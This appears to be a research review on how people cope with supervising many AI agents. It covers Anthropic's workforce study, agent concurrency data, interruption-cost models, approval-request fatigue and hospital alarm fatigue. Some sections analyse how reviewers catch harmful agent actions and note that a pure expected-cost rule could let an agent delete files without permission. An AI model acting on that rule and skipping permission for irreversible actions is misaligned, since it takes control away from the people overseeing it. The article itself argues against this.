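Claude spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for human input, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also describes the figure as a share of elapsed time, but the summary accompanying the article describes it as a share of delays. In a one-hour session with ten minutes of delays, Claude would wait for a person for 48 minutes under the first reading and eight minutes under the second.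 The most detailed accounts of the finding support the first reading.

According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, waiting for input also includes time when an agent needed someone to confirm a result or tell it what to do next. An agent that had finished its task and was waiting for another would therefore count.

The 80% figure does not show that employees were overloaded, because a programmer with a single agent could produce the same figure by finishing a page of the document before each reply. Hochstein (2026) also points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If an idle agent costs the business little, letting it wait may be better than interrupting an engineer.

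The amount that agents write is clearer evidence that they produce more than people can check. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Hochstein gives the weekly figures for several departments.

| Department | Hours needed to read a week of agents' output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
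| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, so engineers could not read everything the agents write even if they never slept. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is fast for a contract or a piece of code. But nobody needs to read everything an agent writes. An engineer may need only the final code change and a few test results. The figures show that people have to choose what to read, but they don't measure how well people choose.

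Employees also had trouble telling which requests were urgent. One engineer compared the agents to children who sound equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger. The nurses in Philadelphia had a similar problem with text messages that gave only a room number and the word "monitor".

Employees responded by building tools to manage their agents. Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts requests from other agents, and agents that review one another's work. Employees also wrote standing instructions that answer some of the agents' questions in advance. According to Fortin, the number of these instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year.

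Anthropic's researchers call this kind of activity "meta-work". Its share of employees' interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and it was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. The increase does not show whether the tools saved more attention than people spent building and running them.

Tools that sort agents' requests by urgency also depend on up-to-date information. Agents kept asking one employee for T-shirts and mugs because a months-old document listed that person as the contact for company merchandise. Sorting these requests by urgency would not have helped, because they were going to the wrong person.

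### More output and more strain

Employees were complaining about demands on their attention while producing much more. Financial Express reports that code changes submitted per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. Contracts processed per legal employee roughly tripled, and deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7 times.

Wilmers and colleagues followed 192 engineers who started using coding agents and compared them with 74 who had not yet done so. The adopters' output increased sharply. The comparison helps to rule out causes that affected everyone, such as better models or a busier company. But engineers chose when to adopt the agents, and some may have done so just as they began a project that needed a lot of code.

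The extra code does not seem to have been noticeably worse. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers compared code written by agents with code that the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and part of the project. They found no significant difference in how much of each people deleted or reversed within 90 days. This test would miss faults that nobody had found by then.

Wilmers and colleagues warn that more code does not necessarily mean better code or a benefit to the business. But their results suggest that people can supervise many agents, find it wearing and still get more done than before. It is unknown how much more they would do with fewer interruptions, or whether they could keep up the pace for years.

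The evidence of strain comes mainly from what employees said. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, so 17 interviews can show what kinds of difficulty people have but not how common each one is. In an April 2026 survey, 20% of answers to an open question about how AI had changed people's daily work described a shift from doing the work to "managing Claudes". This doesn't show that 20% of staff made that shift, or that those who did found it tiring.

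The calendar data are also hard to interpret. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and the increase was 16% among technical staff who do not manage people. Hochstein quotes a remark that a break from managing agents usually means going to a meeting. But the company had tripled in size in a year, and growing companies tend to need more meetings whether or not they use agents.

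This is also one AI company's study of its own employees. Anthropic sells the agents and is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it benefits from evidence that the agents make people productive. Its employees know the product unusually well, and one described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. Staff elsewhere may run fewer agents but also be less skilled at managing them.

### How many agents people run elsewhere

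Most people outside the AI companies do not yet supervise several agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They counted two agents as concurrent if their work overlapped by more than 30 seconds. In one week in June 2026, 67% of users with business accounts and 64% of those with personal accounts never ran two agents concurrently, and most of the others never ran more than two.

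By contrast, only 11% of OpenAI's own staff who used Codex stuck to one agent at a time, and nearly 29% had five or more running at some point in the week.

These figures are peaks, and a single short overlap is enough to set one. Daily running time better reflects the usual load. The median OpenAI employee had Codex agents running for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June. For the top 1% of employees, the total was at least 71 hours a day, or about three agents working around the clock. Nobody can supervise agents around the clock, so some of that work must have been unsupervised.

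Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, which covers 30 days of Claude Code use at many companies, shows that peak use can be much higher than usual use. The most agents a user ran at once was one or two for 84% of users, three for 11%, and four or more for 5%. But more than one agent was active for only 6.1% of the time that people used the tool. Even users who had run at least four at once had just one active about 80% of the time.

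Jellyfish Research suggests that people reach an "attention barrier" when they try to manage more than two agents. The usage data fit that explanation, but they would look the same if most people had only one job to do at a time. The data also leave out helper agents that Claude Code starts itself and agents from other companies.

People who ran at least four agents at once also submitted more code, with a median of 2.3 changes an hour compared with none for people who only ever ran one. This is weak evidence that running more agents helps, because the comparison is largely between regular users and people who had barely tried the tool. The single-agent users were active for a median of 0.7 hours in the whole month, compared with 32.5 hours for the others.

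Neither study shows how many agents people had to keep in mind. An agent that has finished and is waiting for instructions is no longer active, but its user still has to remember it.

### Surveys of mental fatigue

Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. Among workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "AI brain fry", the researchers' term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's mental capacity. Those whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those whose work required little.

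Survey respondents also reported how many AI tools they used. Self-rated productivity rose with the number of tools up to three and was lower among people who used more. This resembles the results with 4, 8 and 12 search robots, but a person can run ten agents in one tool or use four tools one after another, so the survey result does not establish a limit of three agents.

People who used AI to take over routine tasks reported less burnout than others. If AI caused that difference, AI's effect on fatigue depends on whether it removes routine work for people or adds output that they have to check.

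Self-reports are good evidence of how people feel but weaker evidence of why. People who oversee a lot of AI may have more demanding jobs in other ways. Each person rated both their oversight and their fatigue, so someone having a bad month might rate both highly. A question that names AI as the cause may lead people to blame it for tiredness they would have felt anyway. Self-reports also can't show how often tired people approve something harmful, because people rarely know what they have missed.

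According to Fortin, who writes for a company that sells software for handling agents' requests, IBM researchers interviewed developers about "vibing fatigue" and linked it to both the stream of permission requests and the effort of switching between tasks. The interviews suggest causes that researchers could test by comparing programmers who run six agents that rarely ask for permission with programmers who run two that ask constantly. The programmers with two agents should end the day more tired if the requests are the main cause, and those with six should if switching is.

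## When an AI system should interrupt a person

Suppose an agent fixing a bug finds a folder of old test data and predicts that the programmer would want it deleted. It can delete the folder, leave it alone or ask. Asking interrupts the programmer's other work, but a wrong guess could waste far more of their time later. Since the 1990s, researchers have treated this kind of choice as a comparison of the expected loss from each option.

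### The expected-cost rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the idea to LookOut, a Microsoft research program that helped people schedule meetings. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened their calendar with the details filled in.

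In the simplest case, the agent can only act or ask, and the person always answers correctly. The agent should then ask when the expected loss it would avoid is greater than the cost of interrupting and answering:

*p* × *L* > *i* + *h*

Here *p* is the probability that acting without asking would go wrong, *L* is the loss if it did, *i* is the disruption to the programmer's other work, and *h* is the time they take to read and answer the question. This test resembles the earlier one for whether an alert is worth checking, except that the agent applies it before sending anything.

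The agent can also leave the folder alone, so it has three options. Horvitz scored outcomes from zero to one, but minutes of the programmer's time work as well. The figures here are invented.

| What the agent does | Cost if the programmer wants the folder deleted | Cost if they want to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | 0 minutes | 60 minutes to restore it |
| Leaves it | 5 minutes to delete it later | 0 minutes |
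| Asks | 1 minute | 1 minute |

If the agent estimates a 90% probability that the programmer wants the folder deleted, deleting it loses six minutes on average, leaving it loses four and a half, and asking loses one. Asking loses the least time whenever that probability is between 20% and 98%. Horvitz's analysis produces the same kind of thresholds, and LookOut let users set them directly.

The range narrows when the programmer loses more time to an interruption. If the programmer is in the middle of an argument and a question would set them back four minutes, the agent should ask only when the probability is between 80% and 93%. If a question would set them back more than about 4.6 minutes, asking is never the option with the least expected time lost.

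Worryingly, this means that an agent that is 95% sure would delete the folder without asking a busy programmer, because the expected loss of three minutes is less than the four minutes lost to a question. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) avoids this by treating permission as a separate condition that no expected benefit can outweigh. An agent that does not know whether it has permission for an external action cannot take it, but can still ask. If the programmer is concentrating, the agent can delay the question, but it cannot delete the folder until the programmer has answered.

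Scerri and colleagues (2002) pointed out in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that LookOut's calculation also ignores the possibility that nobody replies in time. This hardly matters for an offer to open a calendar, because the offer can simply disappear, but an agent may sit idle until someone answers.

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, did include the cost of delay, in a system for email alerts. They measured an alert's value against what would happen without it, since people check their email anyway:

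net value of an alert = loss per minute of delay × minutes until the person would have looked − cost of interrupting

Suppose a programmer loses six seconds for each minute that an agent is stuck. If they would not otherwise check on it for 20 minutes, an alert saves them two minutes and is worth sending if the interruption takes less time than that. If they would have checked after five minutes, the alert saves only 30 seconds.

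### What a question is worth

A question is useful only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. Suppose an agent is 60% sure which of two date formats the programmer wants, and the wrong one would take ten minutes to fix. A question that reveals the right format would save an average of four minutes of fixing compared with guessing. If another program will reformat the dates anyway, the question saves no time, even though the agent is just as unsure.

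An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would treat both cases alike. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that distinguishes them. A language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it calculates how much the possible answers would improve its final choice on average, then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. If the best question's result is positive, the model asks it. Otherwise, it acts.

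One of their tests was a version of Twenty Questions. In some rounds, the model had to identify one of 100 animals for one point, and in others, one of 15 diseases for ten points. The researchers compared their method with several simpler ones, such as asking a fixed number of questions, and gave the simpler methods their best settings for each cost per question. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, after subtracting the cost of questions.

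| Cost per question | Score with the value-of-information method | Score with the best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The method did better at the three lowest costs without any tuning. At the highest cost, the best approach was to ask nothing and score zero, but the method still asked questions and lost almost a point. Poor probability estimates are one possible cause. The models' stated confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases. An agent that overestimates what it will learn will ask too many questions, which hurts its score most when the cost per question is high.

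The researchers chose the penalty for each question, and a tenth question carried the same penalty as the first. Dong and colleagues describe this as a simplification and say the method would work with a better model of people's effort. The calculation also has to allow for questions that people cannot answer. *Asking What Matters* trained a small model to ask about things that were important to the task and that the user would know. The model did as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions.

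### Estimating the cost of an interruption

To use any of these rules, an agent must estimate the cost of an interruption at that moment. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid being disturbed in different situations. If someone would pay a dollar when busy and nothing when free, and the software estimates a 70% chance that they are busy, the expected cost of an interruption is 70 cents.

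To learn when people were busy, the researchers filmed two colleagues at work for five hours each. Both then watched their own recordings and marked when an interruption would have caused low, medium or high disruption. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from computer activity, the person's calendar, sounds in the room and the direction of their gaze.

The model was right 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing each person's most common label. Using computer activity alone, it was still right 64% and 60% of the time. Much of the useful information therefore came from things an ordinary computer can record.

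These results are probably too favourable. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second pieces and tested the model on a random 15% of them, so most test pieces came from moments right next to ones the model had learned from. One person's label changed only 202 times in 9,384 pieces. A test on a different day would have been harder. A model trained on either person was also right less than a third of the time for the other.

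Software can also learn to predict when people are busy from their own reports. In *BusyBody* (2004), Horvitz, Koch and Apacible had a small box appear at intervals for people to report whether they were busy. After several weeks, models for four people predicted their answers with accuracies between 70% and 87%. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often each person was busy. Participants found the boxes somewhat annoying, a drawback in a system meant to reduce interruptions.

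Even a good estimate for the present moment leaves open whether to wait for a better one. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, studied a policy of holding an alert until the person is free or a time limit passes. If the chance of becoming free stays constant, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as:

cost of delay per second < chance per second of becoming free × cost of interrupting

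In records from 113 Microsoft employees, busy periods lasted 43 seconds on average. If an interruption during a busy period wastes two minutes of a programmer's time, each extra second the agent waits saves the programmer about 2.8 seconds on average. The programmer is unlikely to lose that much time for each second the agent is idle, so the agent should wait.

But 43 seconds may be far too short for someone writing a design document. The employees had defined "busy" using simple rules about which program was active and whether the software detected a conversation, so a brief glance at another window could end a busy period. In the recordings of people at work described earlier, people took an average of 434 seconds to reach a major breakpoint. At that average, waiting saves only about 0.28 seconds for each second of delay. Waiting would still be worthwhile for the stuck agent that loses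 the programmer six seconds a minute, but not for one holding up the whole team.

### When more requests mean less careful answers

Horvitz's rule applies to each interruption separately, so it can allow too many even when each one is worthwhile on its own. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes an assistant called Gumbo that used the rule to decide which suggestions to show. Gumbo still sometimes showed too many suggestions in a short time, because the calculation didn't include how many others the user was seeing. The designers added a limit of one suggestion a minute.

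With approval requests, a flood may do more than waste time. If the detection rate falls as requests increase, each extra request makes the reviewer more likely to miss something in the others. The number of harmful actions that a reviewer stops is:

harmful actions caught = harmful actions sent for review × detection rate

In another example with invented figures, an agent attempts ten harmful actions among many harmless ones, and an automatic filter decides which actions need approval.

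| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the reviewer | 100 | 20 |
| Harmful actions among them | 9 | 7 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 90% |
| Harmful actions caught, on average | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The narrow filter lets three harmful actions through without review, yet the reviewer catches more in total. This result depends on how much the detection rate falls. If the reviewer could catch more than 70% of the harmful actions among 100 requests, the broad filter would be better.

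The same arithmetic shows when one more request is worth sending. Suppose detection falls steadily from 90% to 60% between 20 and 100 requests, or by 0.375 percentage points per request. The 21st request then lowers the chance of catching each of the seven harmful actions already sent, reducing the expected number caught by about 0.026. To offset that loss, the new request must have about a 3% chance of being harmful. By the hundredth request, the required chance is nearly 6%. Only two of the broad filter's 80 extra requests are harmful, or 2.5%, so on average sending them reduces the number of harmful actions caught. A filter that could pick out the most suspicious few of the 80 might catch more than either filter.

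To find out which case holds, a team has to measure how many harmful actions each filter forwards. This includes checking a sample of the actions it didn't forward, since reviewers never see the harmful ones it missed. The team also has to measure how often reviewers catch harmful actions under each workload. It could plant the same harmful actions in both streams and randomly assign comparable reviewers to one stream for a full working day. The streams should keep their natural proportions of harmful requests (9% and 35% here), because people miss more problems when they are rare.

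Existing results do not settle whether people catch more harmful actions when they see fewer requests. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but in the experiment with permission rules, people who saw 10 requests caught slightly less than people who saw 18. If the second result held in ordinary use, a filter that showed people fewer requests would save time but lead them to catch fewer harmful actions.

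Counting the problems caught also ignores how serious each one is. If the broad filter alone forwards an action that would delete the customer database, catching 6.3 minor problems instead of 5.4 does not justify keeping that action from the reviewer. This could be true of either of the two actions that only the broad filter forwards. The team would need to multiply each action's chance of being caught by the damage it would do. As with any detection rate, the team should also report how many harmless actions the reviewer refuses.

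### Several agents sharing one person

The earlier queueing formulas show how long agents wait when they share one person, but they take the number of questions as given. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) presents a model in which agents decide whether to ask.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent is building an online checkout and does not know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The answer may be in the project's records. In the meantime, the agent can write the parts of the checkout that do not depend on the answer.

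The model divides time into short periods. In each one, an agent can search the records, do work that does not need the missing information, or wait. It can also submit a question, which stays open while the agent carries on. In each period, the person is available with probability *a* and, if available, can answer one question. If the agent finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. A task is complete when the agent has the missing information and has finished the work.

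The model has four costs:

- *w* for each period in which the task is unfinished
- *c* for each search
- κ for notifying the person of a question
- η for the person's time in answering it

Notifying and answering have separate costs because a withdrawn question has already distracted the person, even though they never have to answer it.

Suppose the checkout agent has no other work left. There is a 60% chance the answer is in the records, and if it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it, so the first search succeeds 30% of the time. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so the next search's chance of success falls to 21% after one failure and about 2% after five. The person is available half the time. Each search carries a penalty of 0.1, and an answer from the person and a period of delay each carry a penalty of 1. How long the agent should search before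 asking depends on the penalty for notifying the person.

| Cost of notifying the person | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

After asking, the agent should keep searching while the person is away, until five searches have failed. A successful search at that stage avoids a total cost of 3, made up of 1 for the person's answer and 2 for an average wait of two periods. Another search is therefore worthwhile as long as 3 times its chance of success is greater than its cost of 0.1.

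Wang, Liu and Wang proved that it can be better for an agent with other work to ask a person sooner than an agent with none. The agent with other work can do it while waiting for the person, whereas a search would take time away from that work. An agent with nothing else to do loses time while it waits, so it may as well search first.

In their example, all the costs are 1 except searching, which costs 0.1. The person is available half the time, and one search shows whether the records contain the answer. If the chance that they contain it is between 42% and 52.5%, an agent with no work left should search first, and an agent with one period of work left should ask at once. At 50%, that extra period of work raises the person's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75%.

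In that example, asking first lowers the total cost for the agent with work left only from 3.60 to 3.55. If each answer had a hidden cost of more than 0.2, such as tiring the person, searching first would be better. The general effect also appears beyond this example. When agents could search repeatedly, one more unit of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings examined.

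### The price of shared attention

With several agents, every answer to one question delays the others. Suppose two agents have finished all their other work and neither can find its answer in the records. If their costs of delay are *w*₁ and *w*₂ per period, the extra cost of sharing one person is:

price of shared attention = min(*w*₁, *w*₂) / *a*

The person should answer the more urgent question first, so that only the less urgent task waits longer, by an average of 1/*a* periods. If the person is available half the time (*a* = 1/2), and each period of delay loses 4 units of value on the more urgent task and 1 on the other, the less urgent task waits an average of two extra periods, which loses 2 units.

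When agents can still search for answers, the best order for a person to answer their questions depends on more than urgency. In another of the paper's examples, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, whose answer only the person knows, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because that agent will probably find the answer and leave the person free for C. No score calculated for each question separately can give the right order in both cases.

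Calculating the best decisions for a group of agents quickly becomes impractical, so the researchers built a policy that estimates them. It calculates the cost of each task alone, adds the extra cost of sharing the person for each pair of tasks, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total. They tested it on 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, which were small enough to calculate the lowest possible cost. The policy's costs were 0.07% above that on average.

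| Simple rule | Average saving from the new policy |
|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 18% |
| Always ask, in random order | 31% |
| Work until stuck, search once, then ask | 29% |

Most of this saving came from better decisions about each task. Putting a price on shared attention, to account for how tasks affect one another, saved only 1.1% on average compared with a version that ignored those effects. In a separate simulation, the saving from the prices grew to 12% with 48 tasks, far more than the number of agents most people run.

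The simulated cases also set low penalties for interruptions. The penalty was 0.1 for notifying the person and 0.5 for an answer, compared with 0.5 to 4 per task for each period of delay. A realistic penalty could be much higher for a programmer who loses their train of thought at every question. The savings would then be different, and the best policy would involve fewer questions.

In a more realistic test, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol carried out groups of four purchasing tasks. For each task, an agent had to choose from four suppliers the cheapest that could deliver in time, without being told the deadline. It could search packets of documents that sometimes contained the deadline, along with outdated drafts and requirements for other purchases. The "person" was a script that always returned the correct deadline.

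The agents made no mistakes, so costs differed only because of when they searched, worked or asked. The new policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two others when the person was always available and searching was expensive. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, it cost 11% less on average than always asking. That figure is uncertain because it comes from ten groups of tasks whose savings varied widely. Agents using the new policy asked an average of 3.0 questions per group instead of 4.0.

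The model's main gap for studying alert fatigue is that the person in it always answers correctly and never tires. The hundredth question is no more of a burden than the first and gets an equally good answer. This may be a reasonable approximation for a few questions about the programmer's own preferences, but it is much less plausible for approval requests, where a tired reviewer may approve something harmful. The person's availability in the model also varies randomly from one period to the next, whereas real people often answer several questions in one sitting.

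### Passing cases to people with limited capacity

Research on "learning to defer" looks at the related choice of whether an AI system should classify a case itself or pass it to a human expert. The system learns from past results which cases the expert handles better. In the usual version, the expert's accuracy doesn't depend on how many cases they receive.

Some researchers have added a limit on the number of cases each person receives. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), each expert can handle a fixed number per period, such as a working day. A daily limit matters because a reviewer could stay within a monthly one while being idle for three weeks and overwhelmed in the fourth. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a system that learns who is good at which cases as it assigns them,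 while keeping to each person's long-run limit.

If the programmer can review only 20 requests a day, the agent should send the 20 that would benefit most from review, even if 50 would pass the expected-cost test. A fixed limit is a simplification, though, because reviewers are more likely to become gradually less careful than to give the twentieth request full attention and the twenty-first none.

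Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) modelled that gradual change in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases the expert has handled in a session. In the model, the expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls. In one example curve, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. Passing the expert an easy case can therefore make them less accurate when a hard one arrives. The same effect made the broad filter worse in the earlier example.

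FALCON learned when to hand cases to the expert by trial and error in simulated sessions, within upper and lower limits on the expert's share of the work. On several sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods that handed over the same share of cases. It also worked with simulated experts whose fatigue followed patterns that were not in its training.

FALCON models fatigue, which Wang, Liu and Wang leave out, but it has no penalty for interrupting someone or keeping an agent waiting. Its experts are simulated too. Their chance of making a mistake depends only on how many cases they have handled, regardless of how difficult the image is. They do not recover during a session, but they start the next one fully rested.

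FALCON also assumes that the expert tires only from the cases it passes on. Writing the design document also tires the programmer, who may ignore requests for reasons other than tiredness, such as a long run of pointless ones. Zhang and colleagues took the general shape of their curves from psychological research on mental fatigue. Before using such a system for approval requests, a team would need to check whether its own reviewers' detection rates follow a similar curve.

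## Ways of reducing interruptions, and what they miss

Researchers have mostly used simulated people to test their formulas for dividing a person's attention. Hospitals, phone users and AI companies have tried simpler methods with real people, such as raising the threshold for an alarm, delivering messages in batches, or letting software answer in a person's place. Each of these methods also removes some chances to catch a problem, so fewer alerts alone don't show that a method works.

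### Changing alarm settings

In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) report the effects of changing the monitor settings in a 20-bed heart and transplant unit. Staff switched off ten kinds of alarm, including some duplicates. They had the monitors average blood-oxygen readings over ten seconds, so that a momentary dip no longer set off an alarm. They also made the most urgent alarms louder and less urgent ones quieter, and gave the nurses extra training.

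Alarms fell by a third, from 87.9 per patient per day to 59.2, but the nurses' opinions of the alarms barely changed. Of the 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after, no more than six changed their answer to any given question.

One likely reason is that arterial blood-pressure alarms, the largest source, still went off about 28,000 times in each ten-week period. They made up 57% of the total afterwards. To compensate for silencing several alarms for extra heartbeats, the unit also lowered the limit on another from ten a minute to six, and that alarm then went off 65% more often. Sowan and colleagues measured alarms and attitudes, but not how quickly nurses responded or how patients fared.

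Larger cuts are possible. *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a cardiac unit went from 87,823 audible alarms a week to 9,967, partly by widening the default limits for heart rate and adjusting settings for individual patients. The hospital attributed no adverse events to the changes. This is reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because to attribute one, staff would have had to trace a patient's decline to an alarm that never sounded.

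*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found that efforts to reduce noise and alarms had varying benefits. It found little direct evidence on whether staff watched patients better with fewer alarms, or whether the improvements lasted.

### Removing and ranking drug warnings

Two US hospitals tried removing trivial drug warnings so that doctors would heed the rest, but the improvement was small in both.

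*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports on a Baltimore hospital that stopped showing moderately serious drug interaction warnings and kept the severe ones. The share of medication orders that set off at least one warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that staff cancelled rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

The percentage rose, but the number of cancelled orders fell, from roughly 3,300 in five months to 2,900. Among orders with a single warning, those cancelled because of an interaction fell from 398 to 175. Some of the cancellations that no longer happened might have protected patients, but the study did not measure harm.

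Staff did not pay more attention to other kinds of warning either. They cancelled 7.7% of orders that duplicated an existing prescription both before and after the change, and the share of orders they cancelled after allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Acceptance of interaction warnings rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but staff may always have heeded the severe ones more often. This can't be checked because the hospital's earlier records did not separate the two levels of severity.

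*Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) avoided that problem by comparing warnings of the same severity. When Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston hid its mildest interaction warnings in 2016, the number of interaction warnings halved, and clinicians accepted 12.7% of the most severe ones, up from 9.1%. However, drug warnings of all kinds fell by only a fifth, from 35 to 28 per 100 orders, so this was a weaker test of fatigue than the halving suggests.

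A year earlier, the same hospital had replaced its own record system with a commercial one. Drug interaction warnings rose from about 2 per 100 orders to 11, and clinicians' acceptance of moderately severe ones fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. The new system had a longer list of interactions, many of them less important, but clinicians also became less likely to accept warnings about the same pairs of drugs. For the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole, acceptance fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

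Wright and colleagues think the design of the warnings mattered more than their number. The old system showed a warning as soon as a doctor chose a drug and required a separate response to each one. The new system saved the warnings until the doctor signed the orders, by which time the doctor had done most of the work, and one click could dismiss them all. The old system had also blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, interrupted doctors for moderate ones and showed mild ones as text that needed no response, while the new system interrupted doctors for all three.

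Evidence for ranking warnings by severity includes *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), which analysed 71,350 warnings at two academic hospitals. Both hospitals used the same service to check for drug interactions, but only one ranked the warnings. Clinicians there complied with 29% of moderately severe warnings, compared with 10% at the other hospital. They also complied with all of the most severe warnings, compared with 34%, but only because they could not override them.

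Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals over the same year, so differences between their doctors, patients or software could account for part of the gap. Wright and colleagues incorrectly describe the gap as the effect of adding ranking to an existing system. Ranking is still a promising idea for approval requests, because a programmer who sees the same box for running tests and for deleting a database has to read the command to tell them apart.

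### Making a warning hard to dismiss

Blocking a dangerous combination of drugs guarantees that doctors comply, but sometimes a patient needs both. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-block in a randomised trial published in 2010 and described by Penn Medicine. It applied to warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people taking warfarin. Doctors could order both only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed them.

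The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the near-block or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. A response counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 57.2% of the near-block warnings and 13.5% of the others.

Of the 194 near-block warnings, about 85 more succeeded than would have at the usual rate. But four patients in that group got one of the drugs late when they needed it, which is one known delay for every 21 additional successes. None came to harm, but the university's review board stopped the trial after about six months. Success was measured by orders rather than bleeds, so the trial cannot show whether the near-block did more good than harm.

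The hospital afterwards had a pharmacist call the doctor about such orders, even though this usual practice had changed far fewer of them. On a call, the doctor can explain a good reason for the order.

Blocking an AI agent's action usually does less harm, because the agent can wait while a programmer looks into it. In an emergency, however, an engineer restoring a broken service may need the agent to do what the block forbids, and the time spent getting round it prolongs the outage. Hard blocks are therefore best kept for actions that are never urgent, or for settings where someone can lift them quickly.

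### Delivering messages in batches

Software can also hold messages and deliver them together at set times. Unlike delivery at breakpoints, this does not require a guess about what the person is doing.

For *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues recruited 237 smartphone owners in India. After a week of normal use, an app controlled when their notifications arrived for two weeks. Some people got them as usual, some every hour, some at 9am, 3pm and 9pm, and some not at all. Everyone could still open their other apps to look for messages. The table gives average ratings from surveys completed each evening or once a week.

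| Rating | As usual | Every hour | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted by notifications (1–7) | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| Inattention (1–5) | 2.52 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| Stress (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Productivity (1–7) | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Missing important notifications (1–7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |

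Getting notifications in three batches a day helped people concentrate and feel less stressed, though they worried more about missing something. They also unlocked their phones about a third less often. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear effect. People who got no notifications felt the least interrupted, yet they were no more attentive than usual and were more anxious. Fitz and colleagues suggest that worrying about missed messages took up the attention these people gained from being interrupted less.

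Most of these results are participants' own ratings, and the participants knew how their notifications were being delivered. The researchers also tested more than 20 outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a few of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Batching suits an agent's questions if the agent can keep working without the answers. Suppose it works for ten minutes between questions, and the software delivers questions on the hour. If each question stops the work, the agent will be idle 50 minutes of every hour. With three deliveries a day, a question at 9.05am would wait almost six hours. But if the questions are about how to word four error messages, the agent can use temporary wording and keep going. The programmer can then answer all four together and has to find their place in the design document only once.

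A question about the goal of the task is a poor candidate for batching, even if the agent could continue without an answer, because it might spend the time building the wrong thing. Batching approval requests is also risky because people can answer them all at once. The commercial system in Boston delivered its warnings in a batch, and clinicians could dismiss them all with one click. A list of 20 commands with an "approve all" button would encourage the same response.

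### Letting software decide

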